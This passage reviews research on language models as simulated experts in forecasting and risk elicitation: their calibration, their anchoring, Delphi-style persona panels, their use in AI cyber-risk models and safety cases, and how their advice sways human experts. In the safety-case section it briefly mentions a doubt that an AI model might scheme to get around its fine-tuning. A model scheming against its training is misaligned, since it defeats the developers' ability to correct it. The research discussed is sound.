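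The models' stated uncertainty was a poor guide to their errors. Their distributions were too narrow in health and company finance but too wide in salaries. In the health data, the models tended to be more accurate when they stated less uncertainty, but this did not hold reliably for company finance or salaries. An organizer therefore can't simply keep only the estimates with narrow ranges. Asking for percentiles instead of a mean and standard deviation made no important difference. Neither did changing the system prompt or, for o4-mini, the reasoning effort, which controls how much reasoning the model generates before it answers.

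### Narrow ranges and how to widen them

Newer models did no better at this in early 2026. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Americans had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% range. The ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and the reasoning effort. The figure was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, 20.0% for GPT-5.2 and 9.5% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

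Larger models were more accurate. The median error was about 23% of the true value for Opus 4.5 and about 90% for Haiku 4.5. More reasoning effort gave no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from low to medium effort but not beyond that. Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's reasoning model looked better at low effort only because they failed to answer many of the harder questions at that setting. With more effort, the models gave somewhat wider ranges, but these did not contain the true value significantly more often.

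These figures suggest how models would do on Cooke's test. A panelist whose 90% ranges contained 9 of 20 seed answers, a little better than the best result here, would have a calibration score of around 0.00001 if the misses fell about evenly on both sides. That is far below the 0.05 threshold, but human experts sometimes score that low. Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights when every expert on a panel scores 0.0001 or less, because performance weights could let one expert who is only slightly less bad determine the whole result. The comparison with people is loose, since human experts answer seed questions in their own specialty and nobody has put Hobor's questions to a human panel.

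Overconfidence this regular is easy to correct. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction. They set aside 30% of the questions and, for each one, divided the distance between the model's estimate and the truth by the width of the model's range. They then found the ratio that about 95% of these questions did not exceed and used it to set new ranges for the remaining questions. For example, if the ratio is 3 and the model answers 20% with a range of 18% to 22%, the width is 4 points, so the corrected range extends 3 times 4, or 12, points either side of the answer, from 8% to 32%. After this correction, most models' ranges contained the truth nearly 95% of the time.

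A panel could use its seed questions for the same purpose. The formula requires at least nine of them for a 90% range. With 20, the correction equals the second-largest ratio, so a single odd question can change it considerably. The method also relies on the real questions resembling the seed questions, which is doubtful when the panel is judging something unprecedented. And it multiplies every range by the same factor. If a model's estimates are no more accurate when its ranges are narrow, the corrected ranges will contain the true value often enough overall, but their widths still won't show which estimates are bad.

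Web search made these estimates worse overall, though it appears to matter most in event forecasting. In a small follow-up with four models, the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. Only GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, and that result could easily be due to chance. Search probably increased the errors because the exact statistic was not online and the search returned a similar one instead.

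### Ten models on SHELF questions

All of these tests gave models questions without evidence, whereas real panels usually start from a shared evidence file. In the summer of 2025, an elicitation researcher gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evidence and instructions that human experts would receive in a SHELF exercise. Using only this evidence, the models had to estimate the length of the largest living giant squid and how much UK mortality would fall if air pollution met World Health Organization guidelines. Each model answered both questions five times.

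Every model gave coherent first judgments with reasons. For the squid, the final medians ranged from about 12 to 18 meters, a spread that would not be surprising among people. When asked to check and revise their answers, about half of the models sometimes changed their numbers in a direction that contradicted their own reasoning, and one did so consistently. A human facilitator would probably notice this, but an automated panel might record it as a considered revision. The trial could not measure calibration because it had only two questions and did not compare the answers with known values.

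### Anchors in the prompt

Models can also be anchored. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this on 50 factual questions. Each prompt asked whether the true answer was higher or lower than a given number, which was either 1.5 times the true answer or the true answer divided by 1.5. The prompt described the number as the output of an unrelated random generator, so it had no value as evidence.

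Jhang's anchoring index is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's two estimates, divided by the logarithm of the ratio between the two anchors. It is 0 if the model ignores the anchors and 1 if its estimates move in proportion to them. For a true value of 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. A model that answers 330 after the high anchor and 290 after the low one has an index of ln(330/290) ÷ ln(450/200), or about 0.16.

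The recent models GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices, as did OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, at 0.039. The small open model Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.946, so it practically repeated the anchor. The strong models' results are limited evidence that they resist anchoring, because in Jhang's pilot GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for a formal test, and an anchor shouldn't change an answer the model already knows. Panels ask about things nobody knows, where an anchor can have more influence. Earlier studies that Jhang reviews had conflicting results. Huang and colleagues found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models even when they were prompted to ignore the number. Until someone tests recent models on questions they can't answer from memory, it makes sense to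 keep example figures and other panelists' estimates out of a model's first prompt.

Asking a model for several estimates is a popular remedy. In people, averaging two guesses that one person makes at different times can improve accuracy. Jhang asked each model for five estimates with weights and took the weighted average. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.946 to 0.338 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.039 to 0.197. On problems that require combining a base rate with a test result, it increased Sonnet 5.5's average error by about one percentage point and slightly reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's.

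A model gives its five estimates in a single response, where each depends on the ones before it, so they are far from independent. The request also changes the estimates. In a later experiment, asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 points, whereas applying weights to estimates the model had already generated changed it by only about 0.05. The order may matter too. In a pilot with the older GPT-4o-mini, asking for five estimates in any order raised the error from 10.9 to 19.3 points, but asking for a single best estimate first and then five in ascending order lowered it to 7.3. The pilot had only four problems in each condition, so the result is worth retesting before anyone builds it into a protocol.

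## Can simulated experts stand in for a human panel?

A panel of simulated experts who get a briefing and a chance to revise their answers has to be tested separately from a model answering alone. Lorenz and Fritz have run the most thorough test of such panels, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025. The panels came close to human experts on probabilities near a known baseline. They were much less reliable on open-ended counts, such as how many criminals would launch attacks, and on how much melting ice will raise sea levels. Several medical studies report higher agreement with experts, up to 95%, but a model could have passed some of those tests without any expertise.

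### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz's method, Scalable Delphi, follows the steps of a Delphi study. Five copies of one model, each with a different persona, receive the same evidence. For cybersecurity questions, the personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst from an anti-virus laboratory, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy gives an estimate, a range and written reasons.

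The mediator, also a model, summarizes the answers between rounds without recommending a value. The panel's estimate is the mean of the final-round answers. GPT-5.1's panel needed about eleven minutes and $11 to repeat the ransomware study, a task that takes human experts weeks or months.

Simulated experts have an advantage over human experts, who can't forget their earlier answers, because an organizer can start a model afresh for every question. The organizer can also remove one piece of evidence and run the panel again to see how much the estimate depended on it.

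### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows the true value of most quantities that a risk panel estimates, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their panels on a related quantity that is known, the success rates of AI systems on cybersecurity benchmarks (standard tasks such as breaking into a program or repairing it). They hid one result and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, the panel saw the success rates of 15 AI systems and estimated the rate of a sixteenth. Across three benchmarks, the estimates had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.95 with the true rates, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error on Cybench was just under five percentage points.

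When the panel saw only numbers, without the names or descriptions of the systems and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell to around zero or below. On BountyBench it remained at about 0.82, because the table contained three results for each system and the panel could infer much of the answer from the visible numbers. Guessing the average for each type of task gave a correlation of 0.79. Expert knowledge therefore contributed little to the high correlation on BountyBench.

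Lorenz and Fritz argue that the collapse on Cybench shows the models reasoned from the evidence instead of remembering published results. But a model that had memorized the results would also fail without the names and recover once it saw them. Their direct checks for memorization are more convincing. When they asked the models to recall Cybench results with no other information, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 points and Opus 4.1 by 13.4, several times the panels' errors. The panels also did nearly as well on AI systems whose results were published after the models' training data ended.

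Filling a gap in a table of similar results is easier than estimating something for which no such table exists. The personas' written reasons can also sound better than they are. In one example from Lorenz and Fritz, a persona estimates GPT-4o's score at around 30% because it is "clearly stronger" than another model that scored 22.5%. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench tasks in May 2024.

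The ranges did worse than the central estimates, as in other tests of language models. They contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, while such ranges are usually meant to contain it 90 or 95% of the time. Lorenz and Fritz set two conditions for a reliable estimator, and part of one is that its ranges contain the true value about as often as intended. The ranges fell short of this, but Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the method passes, while conceding that the spread of its estimates only partly tracks uncertainty. The shortfall may not matter to an organizer who needs only a best guess, but it rules out using the panel's 95th percentile as a worst case.

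### Comparisons with three human studies

Lorenz and Fritz also reproduced three studies with human experts. In the smallest, led by Malcolm Murray, two panels estimated the probability that an attempt to develop malware would succeed with help from increasingly capable AI. The probability without AI was 25%. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of human Panel A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

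The comparison in Lorenz and Fritz's abstract uses only the human panel that was closer to the model. GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A, and Panel A was 16.6 points from Panel B, so GPT-5.1 was at least 11.6 points from Panel B. Opus 4.1's estimates were 12.8 points from Panel A's and generally higher, while Panel B's were generally lower than Panel A's, so Opus was probably almost 30 points above Panel B. When human panels disagree this much, a model's estimates can easily be close to one panel's.

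The second study is the ransomware study with nine experts. Both models' panels stayed close to the human medians on probabilities, such as the chance that a step in an attack succeeds, but not always on counts. The table shows the final medians for criminals using the most capable AI system the experts considered.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
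| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

These differences grow when a risk model multiplies the figures together. The human medians imply 12,000 attempts a year, GPT-5.1's about 8,400 and Opus 4.1's 157,500, or 13 times the human figure. The models' written reasons don't explain the gap. Both sets of reasons included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but the models' estimates of how many attackers those limits would allow differed greatly.

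The ransomware researchers had also tried simulated experts themselves, with five similar personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That panel gave significantly *lower* quantities than the human experts, and it was less uncertain than they were. With much the same personas, then, one Anthropic model came out well above the human panel and another below it. (Fritz is an author of both papers, and both use the same nine experts, so the close match on probabilities has not had a fully independent test.)

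In the third study, published in 2019, 22 specialists estimated how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea levels by four dates between 2050 and 2300. Lorenz and Fritz could use the answers of 14 of them. For 2050, under strong warming, both models gave about 65 millimeters and the human experts gave 120, although Lorenz and Fritz describe the models as tracking the human medians in the near term and diverging later. For 2300, GPT-5.1's estimate was still about half the human figure. Opus 4.1's estimate was 2.6 times GPT-5.1's and much closer to the human figure.

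Lorenz and Fritz then added observations made since 2018 to the briefing and ran GPT-5.1's panel again. Its medians fell by 11 to 28%. Under strong warming, the estimate for 2300 fell from 1,178 to 941 millimeters. They present this as a demonstration that a panel can update quickly, and don't claim that the size of the change is right. Updating in minutes is useful only if the panel gives new evidence roughly the right weight, and this change looks too large. The new observations covered only two to five years, in which the ice sheets had departed from their earlier trend by a few tenths of a millimeter at most.

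### A misread question and a lost outlier

For one question in the ransomware study, human and simulated experts estimated the average ransom once criminals have AI. The models' first estimates were about a third of the human experts'. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and the average payment is $550,000. The human panel started from $550,000. In each model's panel, four of the five personas multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The wording allowed this reading, but the researchers did not intend it.

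Feedback between the rounds then made Opus 4.1's panel worse. One persona had read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the mediator reported that one expert's estimate was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its estimate to $275,000. It explained that it was an outlier and gave no argument about ransoms. The persona in the same position on GPT-5.1's panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

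Delphi's anonymity is supposed to reduce this conformity. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, Bertolotti and Mari (2025) describe an early Delphi in which GPT-4o-mini played all the experts, with randomly chosen nationalities and careers. They consider the bandwagon effect negligible in such panels because no simulated expert has a stronger personality than another. The Opus panel is a counterexample, since a neutral summary was enough to make a persona give up the intended reading.

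Lorenz and Fritz found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the working that a model generates before its answer. Opus 4.1's written reasons, which are all that other panelists would normally see, never mentioned the multiplication. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question more clearly, every persona's starting estimate was within 6% of $550,000. The human experts' answers had also shown that something needed explaining. Without a human panel for comparison, an organizer would have seen four personas agreeing and a fifth moving toward them. It would be sensible to have a person look into every outlier before the panel receives any feedback.

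### Agreement with published panels

Other studies, mostly in medicine, have compared models with the published conclusions of expert panels. Kermansaravi, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, gave eleven models 31 statements from an expert consensus on combining weight-loss drugs with surgery. The models had to answer "agree" or "disagree", and overall, their answers matched the experts' 93% of the time. But the panel had endorsed all 31 statements, so a program that always answered "agree" would have scored 100%, and the test can't distinguish medical knowledge from a tendency to agree.

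The models were unanimous on 29 of the statements, including that drugs can enhance the benefit of endoscopic treatments for obesity, but only 74% of the experts agreed with that one. The models mostly cited small pilot studies, case series and reviews, and there are no good randomized trials on the question yet. Kermansaravi and colleagues warn that agreement may simply reflect an overlap between the published evidence and the models' training data.

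Contamination from training data is hard to remove. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, report that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 95% of the conclusions in six published consensus documents, on subjects from concussion to high blood pressure. They restricted the model to public sources from before each panel's work, but it may already have learned the panels' conclusions in training.

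Speed and Metwally, at Google, also ran a better test, in which six newly recruited clinicians and the model answered 20 questions about chronic insomnia. The model's answers matched the clinicians' in direction on about 19 of the questions (95%). The clinicians' answers were new, so the model could not have memorized them. However, the questions came from one of the six published documents, and the model's training data could have included that earlier panel's conclusions. Speed and Metwally also found that the model's reasons did not reflect practical experience. They propose using it to support small panels of senior experts, and in their later trials each panel still had six people.

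Even without contamination, comparing a model's estimates with the experts' would measure agreement, not accuracy. Suppose a panel gives an event a 10% chance and the true chance is 30%. A model trained on the experts' own papers that also answers 10% will score better than one that correctly answers 30%. The human estimates serve as the standard only because nobody has the true values, and most human experts fail Cooke's calibration test in their own fields. Checking agreement can't show that either side is right, but it is still useful because a large gap can reveal a misread question, as it did with the ransoms.

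### Fifteen models and a panel of economists

A comparison with economists is more informative because the economists often disagreed with one another. In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) gave 15 models 885 propositions from a long-running poll of leading academic economists. They counted how often each model chose the economists' most common answer on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The share ranged from 45.2% for Grok 4.1 to 64.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

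The economists chose the most common answer 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models chose it more often than a typical panelist did. This makes a model a fair guide to mainstream opinion, but it is still a poor substitute for a panel. The models' answers were further from the most common one when the economists were divided, which is when a decision maker has most reason to consult a panel. The models also almost never answered "strongly agree" (0.1% of the time, against 13.1% for the economists), yet they reported higher confidence (7.5 out of 10, against 5.8). Pairs of models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time, compared with 39.1% for pairs of economists.

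Gürdal and Torul also looked for signs of memorization by comparing each model's errors just before and just after its training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale (p = 0.028), as expected if it had partly relied on remembered answers. Claude 3 Haiku's error did not rise significantly (p = 0.664). Both models are old, and one significant result out of two tests is modest evidence. The method would be worth repeating on recent models once there are enough new polls.

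### Consensus without a panel

Delphi studies in medicine often aim for consensus, which models reach very easily. In *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology. The original 24 experts had reached consensus on 78.3% of 180 questions. In mid-2024, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 reached it on 83.3% to 100%, depending on the model and its temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are).

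But each "panel" was one model answering the same question five times, with no personas and no feedback. Consensus meant that the middle half of the answers spanned no more than one point on a seven-point scale. Llama 3 reached consensus on all 180 questions, which is unsurprising because a model gives almost the same answer every time at a temperature of zero. Pantanowitz and colleagues accept that this reflects internal consistency and is not evidence that the answers are right. They also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included the original study, which was freely available online.

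The models' median answers often differed from the experts'. In the best case, GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, the model's median matched the human median on only 46.7% of the questions. Pantanowitz and colleagues report that higher temperatures improved agreement, because fewer of the differences from the experts were statistically significant. But more random answers make real differences harder to detect, and GPT-4o's share of matching medians was almost the same at a temperature of zero (46.1%).

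Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, made a fairer comparison by matching each of 100 human groups with a group of model agents. The human groups had discussed a Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from the answer that one participant had given before the discussion. The human groups reached full consensus between 24% and 57% of the time, depending on how Shao scored them. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, whereas the agents almost always did.

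After Shao adjusted for such differences, the model groups still reached consensus more often, by about 34 percentage points in ordinary chat mode and 44 in reasoning mode. Whether they reached consensus was unrelated to whether they had the right answer. A logic puzzle differs greatly from a risk estimate, but the result is a reason not to use simulated discussion to predict how far real experts would agree.

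### What a persona adds

Gürdal and Torul told every model to answer as an expert academic economist. Scalable Delphi uses varied personas because a single model, asked repeatedly, may give a much narrower range of answers than the real uncertainty warrants. On the ransomware questions, however, Lorenz and Fritz found that changing the persona affected the answers less than changing the model. In the first round, answers differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 between models with the same persona. After the mediator's summary, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

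They also replaced the five cybersecurity specialists with five identical superforecaster personas. In the malware study, this moved the panel's estimates by an average of only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. The specialist backgrounds therefore had little effect on the estimates, but they did affect the written reasons. GPT-5.1's personas mentioned their supposed role or background in about 19% of their reasons, while the human experts never did.

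A persona can have more effect if it comes with a definite point of view. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate John Cochrane, a market-oriented economist, and Emmanuel Saez, who favors more intervention. The two imitations' answers differed by at least three points on the five-point scale for 24% of the propositions. So a model can produce disagreement on request, but this doesn't show that either imitation answers as the real economist would, or that the disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the economy.

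*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) compared persona-prompted models with six human experts on a security survey. The models' answers had little similarity to the humans', and in most cases none by the measure used. The human experts also varied a good deal. Different models rarely gave similar answers, even with the same persona and prompt. On this evidence, a single answer from a simulated "malware analyst" mostly reflects which model was used. The paper recommends treating each simulated answer as a random sample from one model's possible answers.

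Personas may still be useful for drawing out different considerations, such as how a defender would detect an attack or what a regulation requires. But an organizer shouldn't count five personas as five experts. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between base models, rather than by the final spread within a panel, which is too narrow.

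### Simulated panels in AI risk assessment

Researchers already use simulated experts in AI risk assessment, mainly because human panels can't supply enough estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines attack scenarios with numerical estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each risk model breaks an attack into steps and requires estimates of how AI changes the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. The nine models together require thousands of estimates.

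The human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, so the researchers relied on the Claude Sonnet 4.5 personas for the other eight. One cybersecurity expert then checked the results for implausible values. In seven scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

In the one scenario with a human panel, the simulated experts predicted a lower total risk than the human experts did, and the gap widened as the AI became more capable. If the human experts were nearer the truth and the same thing happened in the other scenarios, the risk models understate the danger most for the more capable AI systems, the ones that matter most. A small human panel on one or two of the other scenarios would be a good way to check whether the gap appears there too.

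A second use is in safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, built a panel of 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, all on the small model GPT-4o-mini. The panel answered in up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose estimates had changed less between rounds. This is odd for a Delphi study, because a simulated expert that kept its estimate despite a good argument against it would get more weight than one that revised its estimate.

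Barrett and colleagues first tested the panel on 100 resolved Metaculus questions and found it better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. But the panel's probabilities were also less extreme, and calibration alone is easy to achieve. They then asked the panel for the probability that each of eight doubts about a safety case was justified. Seven of the answers were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth was 19%, for the doubt that a model might scheme to get around its fine-tuning.

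When Barrett and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times, the answers to each question had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 points. They count this consistency as an advantage, and it lets outsiders reproduce the numbers. But a model can repeat the same mistake, and the seven answers were so similar that GPT-4o-mini may have barely distinguished between the doubts.

Safety cases also need more precision than this. Barrett and colleagues worked through a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, each component needed 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If each had only 95%, confidence in the whole would fall to about 70%. A panel whose answers vary by several points between runs can't reliably distinguish 99.3% from 95%. Barrett and colleagues also propose using the estimates to help decide which doubts to investigate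 first. Rough estimates could be good enough for that if the panel can rank the doubts correctly, which nobody has yet tested.

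## Do model estimates anchor the people who see them?

Organizers who keep their human experts may still let them see a model's estimate. In studies that measured the effect, people moved roughly halfway toward an algorithm's estimate. This helps when the estimate is good, but people also move toward bad estimates and can only partly tell them apart. The best-supported precaution, already part of Delphi and IDEA, is to have experts make a private estimate before they see any others. Few studies have tested this directly with language models.

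### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure the pull of advice with the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If an expert first estimates 30%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 45%, the expert has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the model's estimate, a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the model's estimate, and a weight of 1 means the expert adopted it.

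The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it gives a weight of 1.5 to an expert who overshoots the model and says 75%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. This version ignores direction, so an expert who moves away from the model's estimate, from 30% to 15%, gets the same weight of 0.25 as one who moves toward it, from 30% to 37.5%.

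Moving toward advice is not in itself a bias. Suppose the expert's and the model's errors are independent and neither tends to be too high or too low. If their typical errors are E and M, the most accurate mixture gives the model a weight of

E² ÷ (E² + M²).

If the model's and the expert's errors are equally large, the best weight for the model's estimate is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 if the model's errors are typically half as large as the expert's, and falls to 0.2 if they are twice as large. A weight of 0.5 can therefore be too high, too low or right. People usually give other people's advice a weight below 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which the average was about 0.3, and an experiment with algorithmic advice in which it was about 0.45.

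The better test is whether panel members move further toward good estimates than toward bad ones. If they don't, the panel has a problem, regardless of how far they move on average.

### Two forecasting assistants, one of them bad on purpose

The largest experiment on forecasting with a chatbot is Schoenegger, Park and colleagues' *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024). In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities for the end of the following month, including the dollar's price in rubles, the number of commercial flights, and Bitcoin's hash rate (the computing power of its network). One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group could consult an older, weaker model, instructed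 not to give forecasts.

The preregistered analysis compared average errors. The careful GPT-4-Turbo assistant reduced them by 24% and the overconfident one by 28%, a difference that was not significant. The question about Bitcoin's hash rate had a large effect on this result. Many participants may have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and the overconfident assistant's users did better on this question mainly because they gave much higher numbers. Without that question, the careful assistant reduced errors by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a significant difference. The table gives errors in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question.

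| Average error | Control | Careful assistant | Overconfident assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Group medians, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Group medians, without Bitcoin | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Even without the Bitcoin question, an assistant designed to give bad advice made individuals more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that most people have little idea how many flights are in operation, so a number of roughly the right size helps even if it is quite inaccurate. When the researchers asked the overconfident assistant directly, its forecast of flights was 46% too high, yet its users had by far the smallest errors on that question (0.03, against 0.39 in the control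 group). On the exchange rate, which anyone could look up, its forecast was 70% too high and its users did slightly worse than the control group, though the difference may be due to chance.

Experts on a panel usually know the rough size of the answer already, so they have less to gain from a bad adviser than these participants did. The experiment also can't show how strongly anyone was anchored, because participants could consult the assistant from the start and gave no first estimate from which to calculate the weight of advice. The control group had a chatbot too, so the comparison doesn't establish that having an assistant is better than having none.

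The researchers expected the assistants to help less skilled forecasters more, but found no such difference. They also expected the assistants to damage the group forecast by making people's answers too similar. The last two rows of the table show their test of this, a comparison of the groups' median forecasts. With all six questions, the overconfident assistant improved the median. Without the Bitcoin question, it made the median almost twice as bad as the control group's, although its users were still more accurate individually. This could happen if the assistant drew many people toward the same wrong number, so their errors no longer canceled out. But the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data, and they did not measure how similar the forecasts were. They draw no firm conclusion, which seems right. The possibility still matters for panels, because a chatbot is a source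 "that many individuals consult privately" (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026).

No one appears to have directly replicated this experiment with a recent model. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues still relied on it for the claim that AI assistance improves human forecasts, and noted that it does not isolate the reason for the improvement.

### Pathologists and a cell detector

Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the same people repeated the task with an AI prediction on the screen. The AI was an image-recognition system, not a chatbot. It counted cells and marked the ones it had found, so the pathologists could check its work in a way that isn't possible with a bare probability.

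The average weight was 0.51. The pathologists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and the weight was 0.48 without it and 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues call any systematic shift toward the AI's estimate anchoring, which is too broad, since a shift that reduces errors may be sensible. Their appendix has a better test, which separates cases by whether the AI's prediction or the pathologist's own first estimate was closer to the truth. The AI's prediction had a weight of 0.74 in the final answer when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. The pathologists could apparently tell good predictions from bad ones to some extent, but they still moved almost a third of the way toward predictions that were less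 accurate than their own first estimates.

Even this probably makes them look better than they are. Someone whose first estimate was unusually poor would tend to do better on a second look even without help, and that improvement would look like a move toward a good prediction. No group repeated the task without the AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Although the average error fell, some individual judgments got worse. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumor cells, so it matters whether an estimate reaches that threshold. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, a pathologist crossed the threshold to agree with the AI, which corrected a mistake 29 times and overturned a correct judgment 38 times. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result shows that advice can reduce the average error without improving the decisions that depend on the estimates. The 38 overturned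 judgments are about 7% of all assisted estimates, within the range of 6 to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical fields.

### Physicians and planted errors

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. The clearest test with a chatbot is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

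According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of physicians in each group consulted the model. Those who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their scores were lower even though they had been trained and were free to ignore the model. If the flawed recommendations affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores by about 28 points on each.

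Expertise gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system a good reputation, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A panelist who has watched a model get several seed questions right could be in a similar position.

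Anchoring may be weaker in ordinary practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could not reliably identify which notes came from physicians who had help from a chatbot. This suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, but such a test could easily miss an occasional mistake copied from it.

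Bad advice can also make people overconfident. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), wrong advice reduced "I don't know" answers by about 16 percentage points and correct answers by about 18, and made people more confident. Raising the stakes reduced the extra confidence somewhat but did not restore the lost accuracy. An expert on a panel says "I don't know" by giving a wide range. Seeing a model's number might therefore narrow experts' ranges as well as shift their middle estimates, and the weight of advice would not measure that narrowing.

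### Updating on an unexplained verdict

In all of these cases, people could see some of the reasons for the advice or ask about them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied advice given without reasons. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the unknown process that produces the advice.) They showed 377 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. Participants then received an AI's verdict, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. The AI was right 76.3% of the time. Participants' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% in 61.8% of cases before the advice and 66.2% after it, so they would have been right more often if they had always adopted the AI's verdict.

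Participants changed their estimates most when the AI's answer contradicted a view they held strongly, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. Those who had put the probability at 10% or less raised it from an average of 2.5% to 31.8% when the AI's answer was "over", whereas those who had put it between 40% and 50% raised it by only about eight percentage points.

This is close to the reverse of what probability theory recommends. The AI labeled 83% of the people over 21 as "over", along with about 30% of those who were not, so an "over" label should multiply the odds by 83/30, or about 2.8. If the AI's evidence is independent of the participant's, a belief of 2.5% should rise to only 6.6%, and a belief of 45% should rise to about 69%. Participants changed their estimates too much when they were sure and too little when they were unsure. The large changes are partly defensible, because someone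 who says 2.5% and is often wrong was overconfident to begin with, and the AI's disagreement is a good reason to notice that.

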